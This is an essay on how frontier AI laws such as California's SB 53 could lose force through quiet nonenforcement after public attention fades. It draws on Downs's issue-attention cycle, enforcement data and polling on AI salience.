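# The issue-attention cycle and quiet nonenforcement of technology laws

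## How a law can stop working without being repealed

Legislatures often write technology laws after a scandal or an accident pushes a problem into the news, and then the public turns to something else. The economist Anthony Downs described this rise and fall of interest in 1972 and named it the issue-attention cycle. In his account, the problem mostly outlasts the interest. A later legislature can repeal the law, which takes a vote and leaves a record. But a law can also stop working while its text stays the same, if the funding and staff for enforcing it shrink until companies have little reason to obey.

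This question now applies to frontier AI laws, which place transparency, safety-planning or incident-reporting duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three American ones. California came first with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first to require a yearly outside audit. All three laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and put heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law and New York's amended one take effect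 on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of systems. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Only the attorney general can bring a case, for at most $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods's *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. SB 53's main aim, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), is to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, so the law would lose most of its purpose if developers stopped sending reports or nobody read them.

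### Eight endings

A statute can lose its effect in at least eight ways, most of them visible to anyone who looks.

- Repeal. In May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a bill that struck the state's AI Act and put a narrower law in its place, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes.
- Amendment. Congress cut the penalty for missing US fuel-economy standards to zero and left the standards standing; Center for Progressive Reform's *Does Federal Law Still Preempt State Standards for Fuel Efficiency?* calls what remains "just idle talk".
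- Postponement. Colorado had already moved its AI Act's start from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, so the original version never took effect at all.
- Preemption, where a higher level of government overrides a lower one. A bipartisan draft in Congress would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
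- Expiry. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapses unless Congress extends it, which the same draft would do through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).
- Declared nonenforcement. The Obama administration publicly told agencies not to enforce certain immigration and marijuana provisions, an example from the law professor Urska Velikonja's *Accountability for Nonenforcement* (2018).
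- Quiet nonenforcement, where people go on breaking a law and the authority largely stops acting without announcing it. Velikonja points to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which brought 66 enforcement actions in the year to March 2017 and then just one in the months after a new acting director took over that November.
- Policy drift, where the world changes and the text doesn't. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations in training, as its chief science officer wrote (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A law that defines frontier models by that number misses those models, however capable they are.

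Repeal, amendment, postponement and preemption are open changes that somebody has to pass or sign, and opponents can fight them. Quiet nonenforcement requires no such step, which is much of its appeal to an official who dislikes a law. Velikonja explains that new statutes need majorities that presidents rarely have for long, and that withdrawing a regulation requires a public comment process and often leads to a lawsuit, while an agency can enforce less without either. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to act. Announcing such a decision weakens its protection from review. When the Obama administration announced its second program of deferred deportations, Texas and 25 other states persuaded the courts to block it. The CFPB made no announcement, and Velikonja thought a legal challenge unlikely. Deacon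 (2010), in *Deregulation Through Nonenforcement*, had already argued that the court doctrine gives administrations a reason to make policy through nonenforcement, out of public view.

Velikonja notes that the Obama administration had to publicize its first deportation-relief program because almost two million people were eligible for it. A regulator that deals with a few well-advised companies can tell them privately that it won't enforce a law, or just let their lawyers notice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 applies to roughly five to eight companies. *Heckler* concerns federal agencies, and state attorneys general work under their own states' rules, but they too can reach a small group of companies without a public announcement.

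*How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (Nielson, 2017) argues that nonenforcement is often beneficial and in any case inevitable, because some violations are far from anything lawmakers had in mind and agencies have finite resources. A large decline in enforcement is worrying, however, when nobody has to explain it.

### From appropriation to penalty

Enforcing a statute takes several separate steps. A legislature appropriates money, an agency hires staff with it, the staff detect possible violations and investigate some of them, lawyers bring a case, and a court or the agency imposes a penalty. If any step fails, the later ones cannot happen.

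US tax enforcement provides unusually good data on how budget cuts reduce enforcement. The Congressional Budget Office's *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* reports that from 2010 to 2018, the agency's funding fell by about 20% after inflation, its total staff by 22%, and its enforcement staff by 30%. The share of tax returns it examined fell by about 40%, roughly twice the percentage drop in funding, even though people still owed their taxes throughout.

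Hardly any of this requires a public decision. A flat budget buys less as prices rise. A hiring freeze reduces staff without dismissals, and some jobs can lose a larger share of their people than others, which total headcount doesn't show. The number of revenue officers, who handle the most difficult collections, fell by 48%, more than twice the overall decline in staff.

An agency that inspects less finds fewer violations, which makes the record look better. The frontier AI laws rely on companies' own incident reports for much of their detection, and if a developer never reports an incident, nothing in the state's files shows officials that a report is missing. Investigations are mostly confidential, so they can stop without anyone outside the agency knowing. Velikonja describes how the US housing department froze fair-housing investigations after the 2017 change of administration while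 its spokesman insisted there was "no mission shift".

An agency may rely on another office to bring its cases, and that office may have staffing problems of its own. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, refers lawsuits to the Justice Department, which files them. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026) counted 16 such suits in the year after January 20, 2025. Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA's Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds* gives a figure of 86 for the first year of Trump's first term. It also cites an analysis showing that at least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division had left within a year.

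The EPA rejects that picture and says it concluded more cases in that year than the Biden administration did in its last. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* reports that an agency official also said violators were fixing problems faster under a new "compliance first" approach. Both counts could be right, because a concluded case reflects effort from a year or more earlier. *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped*, a piece by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that many of the actions the EPA highlights began under Biden. New filings are a better guide to what an agency is doing now, but they also need careful interpretation. The EPA's less formal administrative cases rose in the early months of the term, though most concerned risk-management plans and municipal drinking water.

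Enforcement can also fail at the last step, the penalty. Under the fuel-economy standards, every earlier step could work and the carmaker would still pay nothing. Some statutes include a private right of action, which lets people affected by a violation sue even if the agency does not act. Under laws such as SB 53, only the attorney general can sue, so no one else can seek a penalty if that office does not act.

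### What a staff cut does to the price of a violation

Invented numbers show the effect on a company. Suppose a statute carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, and a company that breaks it has a 10% chance of paying that maximum. The expected cost of a violation is the chance times the penalty:

0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

Now suppose the legislature halves the enforcement staff, and the chance halves too:

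0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

The text of the law hasn't changed, but if obeying it costs $80,000, a company that considered only money would obey it before the cut and stop afterward.

The chance of a penalty could fall by more than the staff does, because it is the product of the chances at each step of enforcement. Suppose the state has a 50% chance of detecting a violation, a 50% chance of then investigating it, a 50% chance of bringing a case and an 80% chance of winning the penalty, which together make 10%. If each of the four falls by a tenth, the result is about 6.6%, and about a third of the deterrent is gone. The tax figures show something similar. Examination rates for corporations with at least $20 billion in assets fell from 98.0% in 2010 to 49.9% in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internal Revenue Service's Enforcement Budget and Tax Compliance*,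 while enforcement staff had fallen by 30% by 2018. However, an agency can assign its remaining staff to the worst offenders, and their chance of a penalty may barely change.

The $1 million matches California's maximum fine per violation, and the state's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. For a company with that revenue, an expected cost of $100,000 is 0.02% of a year's revenue, and $50,000 is 0.01%. Even a certain fine of the full $1 million would equal less than 18 hours of revenue. Neither expected cost looks like much of a threat, so if such a company obeys, the main reason is probably something else, perhaps its reputation or the fear that the state will count many violations at once. Those pressures may depend on public attention even more than the attorney general's budget does.

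### Telling a faded law from an obeyed one

A case counts as fading only if the law is still in force, violations continue, and enforcement effort fell after public attention fell. The first condition rules out every form of open change, such as repeal.

Under the doctrine of desuetude, a law can become void through long disuse. In *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992), West Virginia's highest court considered a lawyer who had negotiated repayment from a man who embezzled from the lawyer's father's company. A 1923 statute against taking money in return for not prosecuting appeared to forbid the bargain. The court dismissed the charges and held the statute void as applied to victims seeking their money back. Under its test, a statute becomes void through desuetude only if the offense is wrong solely because a statute forbids it, people have violated the statute openly and pervasively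 for a long time, and the state has had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

Quiet nonenforcement would usually fail that last condition because it is not conspicuous. Federal courts have been reluctant to use the doctrine, and Velikonja puts the necessary period of disuse at a decade or longer. A technology law whose enforcement has faded over four or five years therefore keeps its full legal force, and the next attorney general can resume enforcing it without anyone's approval.

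The best-known examples tend to fail the test about timing. Enforcement at the CFPB and the EPA dropped after a change of administration, and the tax agency's examinations dropped after budget cuts. These cases show how the chain breaks, but they don't establish that a loss of public interest broke it. Showing that would require records of both attention to the particular problem and enforcement effort, with attention falling first. Even then, the order of events would only suggest a cause, because an election or a recession can reduce both.

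Continuing violations are harder to establish. An absence of cases is not enough, because a law that everyone obeys also produces none. Suppose eight companies, the upper end of the Brookings estimate, each break the law once and independently face a 5% chance of a penalty, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that none is penalized is 0.95^8, or about 66%. If all eight obey, it is 100%. A year without penalties is likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence of whether companies are complying.

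Evidence of violations has to come from a source other than the enforcer's own cases. The tax agency separately estimates how much tax goes unpaid, an average of $441 billion a year for 2011 to 2013, so it can show that noncompliance persists whatever happens to audits. The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia drew on an older case about Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, which dated from 1879. The record in that case showed only one attempted prosecution, although drug stores sold contraceptives openly. Compliance with parts of the frontier AI laws is also publicly visible, because anyone can check whether a developer has posted a safety framework on its website. But an incident that a developer unlawfully fails to report may come to light only if an employee speaks up or the harm becomes public.

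## The issue-attention cycle and public attention to AI

Anyone who blames a law's decline on fading public interest needs a reason to expect interest to fade and a record of when it did. Downs gave a reason in "Up and Down with Ecology", where he argued that the public's sense of a domestic "crisis" follows a regular cycle of excitement and boredom more closely than it follows real conditions. He was writing at a time when Americans' views of the environment had changed much faster than the environment had. Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces the core of the article.

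### How an issue rises and falls

Downs's cycle has five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but most people pay no attention. Conditions are usually far worse at this stage than they will be once the public notices. Downs thought this had been true of racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States.

A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, can then push the issue into the second stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People become frightened but also confident that society can soon fix the problem. Downs attributed this confidence partly to pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem has a solution. If a legislature acts at this stage, it does so when voters' expectations are highest and before they have thought much about what a solution would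 require.

The third stage begins as people learn what solving the problem would require. A real solution would take a great deal of money, and large groups would have to give something up, because the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit people, often millions of them. Cars, for example, cause smog and congestion, but Americans keep buying them because they like being able to get around. Sometimes a new technology can remove the harm without requiring any sacrifice except money. Downs wrote that Americans at first expect this of nearly every problem, but that the most pressing ones usually involve one group exploiting another or denying it something.

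In the fourth stage, interest declines as more people grasp the cost. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. Most people feel some mixture of these. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage and draws attention away because it is newer. The old issue passes into the fifth, post-problem stage, where it gets little attention apart from "spasmodic recurrences of interest".

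### The institutions that "almost always persist"

Downs wrote that new institutions, programs and policies may appear while public interest is high, and that these "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. He added that a problem that has been through the cycle almost always gets more attention and public effort, on average, than one the public has yet to discover.

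His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Congress created in 1964 to run President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. By 1972 poverty had faded as a central public issue, but the office still existed. Downs judged that many of its programs had achieved significant success with far less money than was needed to reduce poverty decisively.

President Richard Nixon's budget of January 1973 included no money to continue the office, and its acting director, Howard Phillips, began closing it down. Unions and local antipoverty groups sued, and in April a federal judge ruled that Phillips could not dismantle an agency that Congress had authorized and funded. Congress replaced the office with the Community Services Administration in a law that took effect in January 1975. In 1981 Congress abolished that agency and turned its local grants into a block grant for the states. Two of the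 office's best-known programs, the preschool program Head Start and the Job Corps, which trains young people for work, had moved to other departments in 1969 and outlived both agencies.

So the agency lasted nine more years under two names, and parts of its work continued much longer. It was ended openly, by an act of Congress. Phillips had tried to close it without one and failed, partly because he acted openly and gave his opponents a decision to challenge. If he had left vacancies unfilled and grant applications unprocessed, a court might have had much less to review.

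One agency isn't enough to confirm a general rule. Political scientists later compared federal agencies' histories with public opinion and found that governments create and reorganize agencies most during a peak of concern or just after it. But even if Downs was right that institutions persist, he was describing only their survival, and his own example was an office with too little money for its task. A state could fit his prediction by keeping an AI safety law and an office to receive reports, even if nobody read the reports.

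### Weak points in the model

The issue-attention cycle is hard to refute because its stages can last any length of time, they "almost always" come in order, and the last one allows for revivals. Nearly any series that rises and then falls will fit, even if it rises again later.

Critics have also objected that the cycle has too many stages, and that Downs neglected how attention can be sustained and how links between issues can raise or suppress it. The objection about links is a little unfair, because Downs did write that parts of an old problem may become attached to a new one that dominates the news. But he treated this as something that happens to an issue after it has faded, never as a way for an issue to stay prominent.

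The environment, Downs's own test case, supports his idea only in part. He expected interest in it to fade more slowly than interest in other problems, partly because pollution threatens nearly everyone. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows later recalled that the excitement after the first Earth Day in 1970 lasted almost a decade. She had watched the media take the subject through "two full turns" of discovery, exaggeration, backlash and neglect. A law passed in the first turn therefore got a second period of public interest, which a single-peak model would not predict.

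Attention can also fall much faster than Downs's explanation suggests. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed children at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote. By October, after Congress had passed a gun violence law, the share had dropped 17 points (Gallup, 2022). Four months is hardly long enough for the public to discover what a law costs and become discouraged. Boredom, other news, or a feeling that Congress had dealt with the matter explains the drop better. If that last explanation is right, passing a law can itself reduce the attention the law will later need.

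Public attention to abortion also rose and then fell, but over a longer period. The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked people which problems they wanted the government to work on. The share who named abortion or women's rights was 2% in 2020, 16% in December 2024, and 4% in December 2025.

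### Do Downs's conditions fit AI?

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. He wrote that these generally have three features to some degree: a minority suffers far more than everyone else, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself.

The suffering minority he had in mind numbers in the millions but is usually less than 15% of the population. AI's current harms mostly fit this description, since only a minority have lost work to it or fallen victim to a deepfake. Fear of harm is more widespread. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. If a large share of workers did lose their jobs this way, AI would become a problem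 for the majority and would probably hold public attention as the economy does.

Catastrophic risks are harder to place in the cycle. If someone used AI to design a pandemic, or people lost control of a powerful system, everyone would be exposed, so on a literal reading of Downs's condition such risks should escape the cycle. But his reason for the condition was that most people "do not suffer directly enough" from a problem to keep their minds on it, and nobody is suffering yet from a future catastrophe. In that sense the risk fits his reasoning even better than poverty did, at least until a disaster occurs, after which it might not fit at all. Pollution is a poor comparison because people could see and smell it.

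Polling suggests that a widely perceived threat does not hold public attention by itself. Gallup found that 87% of Americans think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States within two decades, and 43% think it very likely. Yet hardly any Americans name technology when asked about the country's biggest problem.

AI benefits a powerful minority, the companies that build it and their investors. It also benefits many users, though they may not give it much credit. In *Seductive Salience*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that the gains from a general-purpose technology mostly arrive as slightly higher growth or a drug that reaches patients years later, whereas a local burst of layoffs is easy to see. He adds that heavy use of AI doesn't seem to have improved its "horrible approval ratings".

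Frontier AI laws require less of the public than the remedies Downs had in mind. Fighting smog meant asking millions of drivers to change their habits, whereas SB 53 puts duties on only a handful of companies and requires no sacrifice from voters. The public is therefore unlikely to go through Downs's third stage, in which people turn against a remedy once they learn what sacrifices it involves, and more likely to get bored. The companies do bear the burden of complying, so they have a reason to keep tracking the law after everyone else has stopped.

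AI fits the last of the three conditions, a lack of excitement, least well. It stays in the news because of new models, new scares, and events such as the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. But the laws deal with a duller subject than AI in general. Downs observed that interest in the causes of riots fell sharply when television stopped showing riots every night. A late incident report or a safety framework with a missing section provides no such footage in the first place. People could stay fascinated by AI for years and pay no attention to whether developers comply with SB 53.

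### Attention to AI since 2022

Pollsters ask about AI in two ways. In some polls, they name a subject and ask how worried people are, which measures stated concern. In others, they ask people to name whatever is on their minds, which comes closer to measuring salience. The two methods can give very different results. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports that in April 2026, 73% of adults told the Pew Research Center that the affordability of health care was a very big problem for the country. When Gallup asked an open question that same month, only 3% named health care.

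Gallup asks people by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and records their answers in their own words. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults between July 1 and 19, 2026, with a margin of error of four points. People may give more than one answer, so the monthly totals exceed 100%. AI has no separate category, and the nearest one is "Advancement of computers/technology".

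The table gives the percentage of people who named each problem in 2026.

| Problem | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, poor leadership | 32 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Immigration | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | <0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Health care | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Unemployment, jobs | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
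| Environment, climate | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Computers, technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 |

Immigration's share doubled in a month and then fell by more than half by May. The war's share rose from almost nothing to 8% and then fell most of the way back. Answers to the question therefore reflect sudden changes in attention, but they have shown none for AI.

Earlier results look the same. Technology never rose above 1% in the seven months to May 2024 (Gallup, 2024). In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, nobody in the sample gave an answer that Gallup filed under technology. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts the most recent figures slightly higher, at 1% in August and September 2026. That might be the start of a rise, and the August reading followed the Hugging Face incident. But Gallup rounds its figures, so a change from 0.4% to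 0.6%, or two or three people in a sample of 1,200, is enough to bring the reported figure to 1%.

Asking people for only the most important problem can miss a good deal of interest in other problems. AP-NORC's poll of 1,146 adults, conducted December 4 to 8, 2025, let people list up to five problems for the government to work on in 2026. In that poll, 12% listed the environment, which rarely gets more than 1% in Gallup's. AI was not in the top ten, but taxes, in tenth place, got 13%, so several percent of people could still have listed AI. Gallup's categories may also miss some interest in AI, because Gallup probably counts "layoffs" under unemployment even when the person answering has AI in mind.

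Other polls give people a fixed list of issues, so AI can appear in the results only if the pollster includes it. Pew's survey of April 20 to 26, 2026 asked 5,103 adults about 13 national problems, and AI was not among them. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. But AI had gained more in importance over the past year than any other issue, and most voters now rated it above guns, climate change and abortion. Of all the measurements, this poll is the best evidence that people are ranking AI higher than they used to.

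AI was a minor issue before the midterm elections of November 2026. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the economy ranked first in Pew's October survey. The economy, health care and the war with Iran led in Gallup's (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). In the April edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staffers, 6% expected AI and data centers to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living.

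Pew has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. Concern therefore rose soon after ChatGPT's release and stayed near that level. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found less change. Its 2,519 respondents had mixed views of AI's risks and benefits in October 2025, broadly similar to those in the group's 2022 survey. The two groups asked different questions, but neither found that concern had collapsed after an early peak.

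People also feel that they know more about AI. In a web survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 68% called themselves somewhat or very knowledgeable about it, up from 60% in 2025. Separate Gallup research found that majorities favor government regulation of AI and testing by independent experts. A poll cited by EconoTimes found 72% opposed to an AI data center in their own community. Pollsters have also begun to treat AI as a campaign issue. In September 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll asked which party voters trusted more to handle it, and *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead. None of these questions measures salience, since a person can favor regulating AI without thinking about it between polls.

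The volume of news is not conclusive evidence of public concern about AI either. ChatGPT's release brought AI substantial public and political attention, yet Gallup's technology category was still empty a year later. News counts measure what editors publish, and people who read about AI every day may still tell Gallup that prices are the biggest problem.

These measurements do not show a completed cycle. Salience has been close to zero since at least late 2023, so it has not peaked and declined. Stated concern rose once and held, and by 2026 fear for jobs and the importance voters give AI were both rising. The pattern looks more like a slow rise from a very low base than several waves. Politicians and journalists may well have had waves of interest that the wider public didn't share.

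Forecasters expect the rise to continue. On the forecasting site Metaculus, one snapshot of the question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* shows an estimate of 11.7% for Gallup's January 2028 figure, and another shows 19.3%. Even the lower estimate would put AI about level with immigration's share in July 2026. It would also be more than ten times the technology category's share in September 2026, so the forecasters expect a sharp break with the past three years.

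California, New York and Illinois thus passed their frontier AI laws without the mass alarm of Downs's second stage. By Gallup's measure, AI in late 2026 is still near the pre-problem stage, when experts and interest groups are worried but most people are not thinking about the problem. Fading public attention is therefore a less plausible explanation for any nonenforcement, because the wider public was never very attentive. But it also means that enforcement has depended from the start on a small number of legislators, officials, advocates and reporters, who can lose interest without any change in the polls.

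### The window after ChatGPT, and the case against salience

Organizations that worried about frontier AI saw ChatGPT's release as a policy window, a short period in which a new law becomes possible. Two years later, Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged that they had tried to achieve more than the window allowed. California's earlier and more demanding bill, SB 1047, had failed and created an organized opposition. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI was in danger. The EU had used up a lot of goodwill in passing its AI Act. Britain was the exception, because a new government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments on safety.

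He blamed the timing, because advocates wanted rules for dangers that had mostly not yet appeared. They had to describe those dangers vividly, and they lost credibility when one was slow to arrive. Companies would have to deal with the paperwork at once, while the benefit of avoiding a future disaster would be invisible for years. In Downs's terms, people would face the costs of the third stage before they had any evidence that the law was worth having. Leicht also thought alliances had hurt the cause. Safety advocates acquired the enemies of every group that joined them, and their opponents got to know one another and would organize faster next time.

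Leicht thought governments should have spent the first window funding and protecting their AI safety institutes, which had built up expertise and met far less resistance than binding rules. The institutes could then speak with authority when the next window opened. This is close to Downs's claim about what survives a period of high interest, and events have partly supported it. Leicht's worry about Biden's order came true within seven weeks, when President Donald Trump revoked it. The American institute outlasted the order, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title. Much like the Office of Economic Opportunity, it survived under a new name and with a different task.

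Leicht's view of legislation has held up less well. He doubted that two years of advocacy had made a comprehensive safety law much more likely by 2028. Three states have since enacted frontier AI laws. In his defense, these are mostly transparency laws and far from comprehensive. Still, they passed when few people named AI in response to Gallup's question, so legislators evidently did not need a burst of public attention to act. Leicht noted that his case for waiting would be weaker if AI's risks arrived in sudden jumps, without earlier warnings.

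In *Seductive Salience* he goes further, arguing that advocates should often avoid public attention even when they can get it. Once an aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, he expects policy on it to follow the country's general mood. He expects people to blame AI if unemployment rises for any reason, and politicians to fit the subject to what they already believe, so an opponent of corporate power will see another corporate abuse. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have taken up AI safety, and he considers their bill a warning because he thinks it is too imprecise to make anybody safer.

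Leicht therefore divides AI policy into two kinds. Large-scale redistribution after job losses could never pass without strong public support, so its advocates should prepare sensible proposals before public attention arrives. Frontier safety rules need precision, and a slightly wrong version may do more harm than good, so he would have experts and companies settle them with relatively little public attention. He admits that this delays the public's say, which troubles him, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first and let voters judge the result. Another objection, which he calls a rational response from advocates, is that companies will spend heavily to block any rule unless the public is angry. He warns companies that refusing to compromise will bring them worse regulation later.

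Polls support part of this. Attention to guns in 2022 and to the Middle East war in 2026 changed too quickly to be a good basis for careful drafting. There is less support for the idea that advocates have already lost control of public feeling about AI, since few people name it unprompted. The bigger difficulty comes after a law passes. Leicht observes that public anger is good at stopping things. A coalition that ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction helped defeat proposals in Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws, but it began to split over what to do instead. Such a coalition could mobilize again to save SB 53 from repeal or preemption, because a vote has a date and somebody to blame, while quiet nonenforcement has neither. If California's attorney general let incident reports pile up unread, most voters would not know that the reports existed.

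## Theories of what happens to enforcement when attention falls

Downs explained why people lose interest in a problem, but he said little about what officials do next. Habit or professional pride could lead an attorney general to keep enforcing a law that voters have forgotten. Several political scientists have given reasons to expect enforcement to decline after the public loses interest, and others have given reasons to expect it to last or recover.

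### Why enforcement might decline

Murray Edelman thought that passing a law could itself make the public lose interest. *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) distinguishes wanting resources, such as lower prices, from wanting symbolic reassurance that a threat is under control. People who wanted reassurance may stop pressing the government once a law passes, whether or not prices fall. The regulated companies keep pressing because they care about the money.

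Edelman (1973) argued in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* that governments keep regulatory laws that fail to protect consumers because politicians still win votes by supporting them and anxious people feel safer knowing the laws exist. Reassurance works best when a danger worries many people and the facts are hard to judge. Few consumers, for example, can tell which price ceilings protect them and which protect the company. Edelman thought new pollution laws gave worried people "a sense of victory" even when it was far from clear that anyone had the money or will to enforce them against influential polluters.

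Edelman's theory predicts that a law will survive with weak enforcement and that the public will calm down soon after it passes. Concern about guns fell in 2022 after Congress acted, which fits this well. Frontier AI also has the ambiguity Edelman described, since few voters could tell a good safety framework from a bad one. But he assumed a large, anxious public, and hardly anyone named AI when Gallup asked about the country's main problem. So if SB 53 reassured anyone, it was probably the legislators and advocates who worked on it.

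He also recognized that symbols have little effect on people who can see the results for themselves. Black residents of American cities, he wrote, judged progress toward equality by their daily lives, not by news of civil rights laws. A harder problem for the theory is that in most polls, a reassured public looks the same as one that has lost interest or one whose problem the law has solved. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask people whether they think the law is protecting them.

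Legislators can benefit from passing an ambitious law and then underfunding it. *Congressional Self-Interest, Bureaucratic Self-Interest, and U.S. Environmental Policy Implementation* (Lyons, 2000) cites surveys in which at most 10% of voters say they can identify anything their representative has achieved or voted for. Members of Congress can therefore take credit for a bold goal, such as the 1972 clean water law's aim of eliminating the discharge of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985, and leave an agency to fail at it. According to Lyons, the environmental laws of the 1970s seldom, if ever, came with enough money to reach their goals, so agencies had to drop some of their legal duties. Environmental groups then pressed for more detailed laws, including a 1986 toxic-waste law with 150 deadlines. Lyons thought this produced lawsuits and conflicting requirements that agencies largely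 could not enforce. If he is right, weak enforcement should not be blamed too quickly on fading attention, because an agency that never had enough staff may have enforced the law weakly from the start.

Marver Bernstein focused more on what happens inside the agency. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he described regulatory commissions as passing from gestation through youth and maturity to old age. A reform movement creates the agency and supports it while it is young. The movement then breaks up, partly because administration is undramatic and people assume the agency is looking after them. The industry stays and deals with the agency constantly. Officials come to rely on the industry's information and goodwill, and eventually they protect the companies they were supposed to control, which political scientists call capture.

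Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, tested Bernstein's life cycle against two other explanations. One was that industries want regulators from the start, to manage a cartel. The other, Weingast's own, was that legislators serve whichever groups affect their elections. On this account, an agency drifts toward the industry when a mass movement fades, but it can recover if voters start to care again.

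Weingast compared the theories using the budgets of agencies regulating consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. He reasoned that protecting unorganized consumers costs an agency more than serving an organized industry, so appropriations should show whom Congress wanted the agency to help. His theory fitted best for every agency except the Food and Drug Administration, where none of the three theories fitted well. Weingast called these results preliminary, and they rest on an indirect measure. For the Consumer Product Safety Commission he had budgets only for 1974 to 1976, too short a period to show how an agency changes with age. Still, his cases of agencies reviving are a problem for Bernstein's theory, which holds that agencies normally end in decline.

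James Q. Wilson offered a way to predict which laws are vulnerable. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Some laws impose costs on a few companies and spread the benefits across the population. Each company has a strong reason to fight such a law, while each beneficiary gains too little to organize. The law therefore needs a policy entrepreneur, someone who can use a scandal to mobilize people who would normally stay out. R. Shep Melnick writes that entrepreneurs in Congress, usually allied with public interest groups, have a key role in regulation by four federal agencies, including those for workplace and highway safety.

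SB 53 fits Wilson's description closely, because a handful of companies pay for a small reduction in a risk that everybody shares. If the entrepreneur retires or takes up another cause, the companies will still have their lawyers and lobbyists. But Wilson did not think capture was inevitable. An agency's professional staff may care about their reputation among other professionals, and advocacy groups can outlast the scandal that made them prominent. His scheme is better at identifying who has an incentive to weaken enforcement than at predicting whether they will succeed.

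### Losing effect without a decision

Edelman, Bernstein and Wilson all describe officials who do less than they could, but policy drift can happen even while officials do what they did before. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that drift often has political causes. People who dislike a policy don't have to change it if they can stop others from updating it.

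His example was a 1974 federal law, mainly about workplace pensions. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and then only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, even as the number of uninsured Americans grew and states tried to respond. The same could happen to AI laws that define their scope by a fixed amount of computing.

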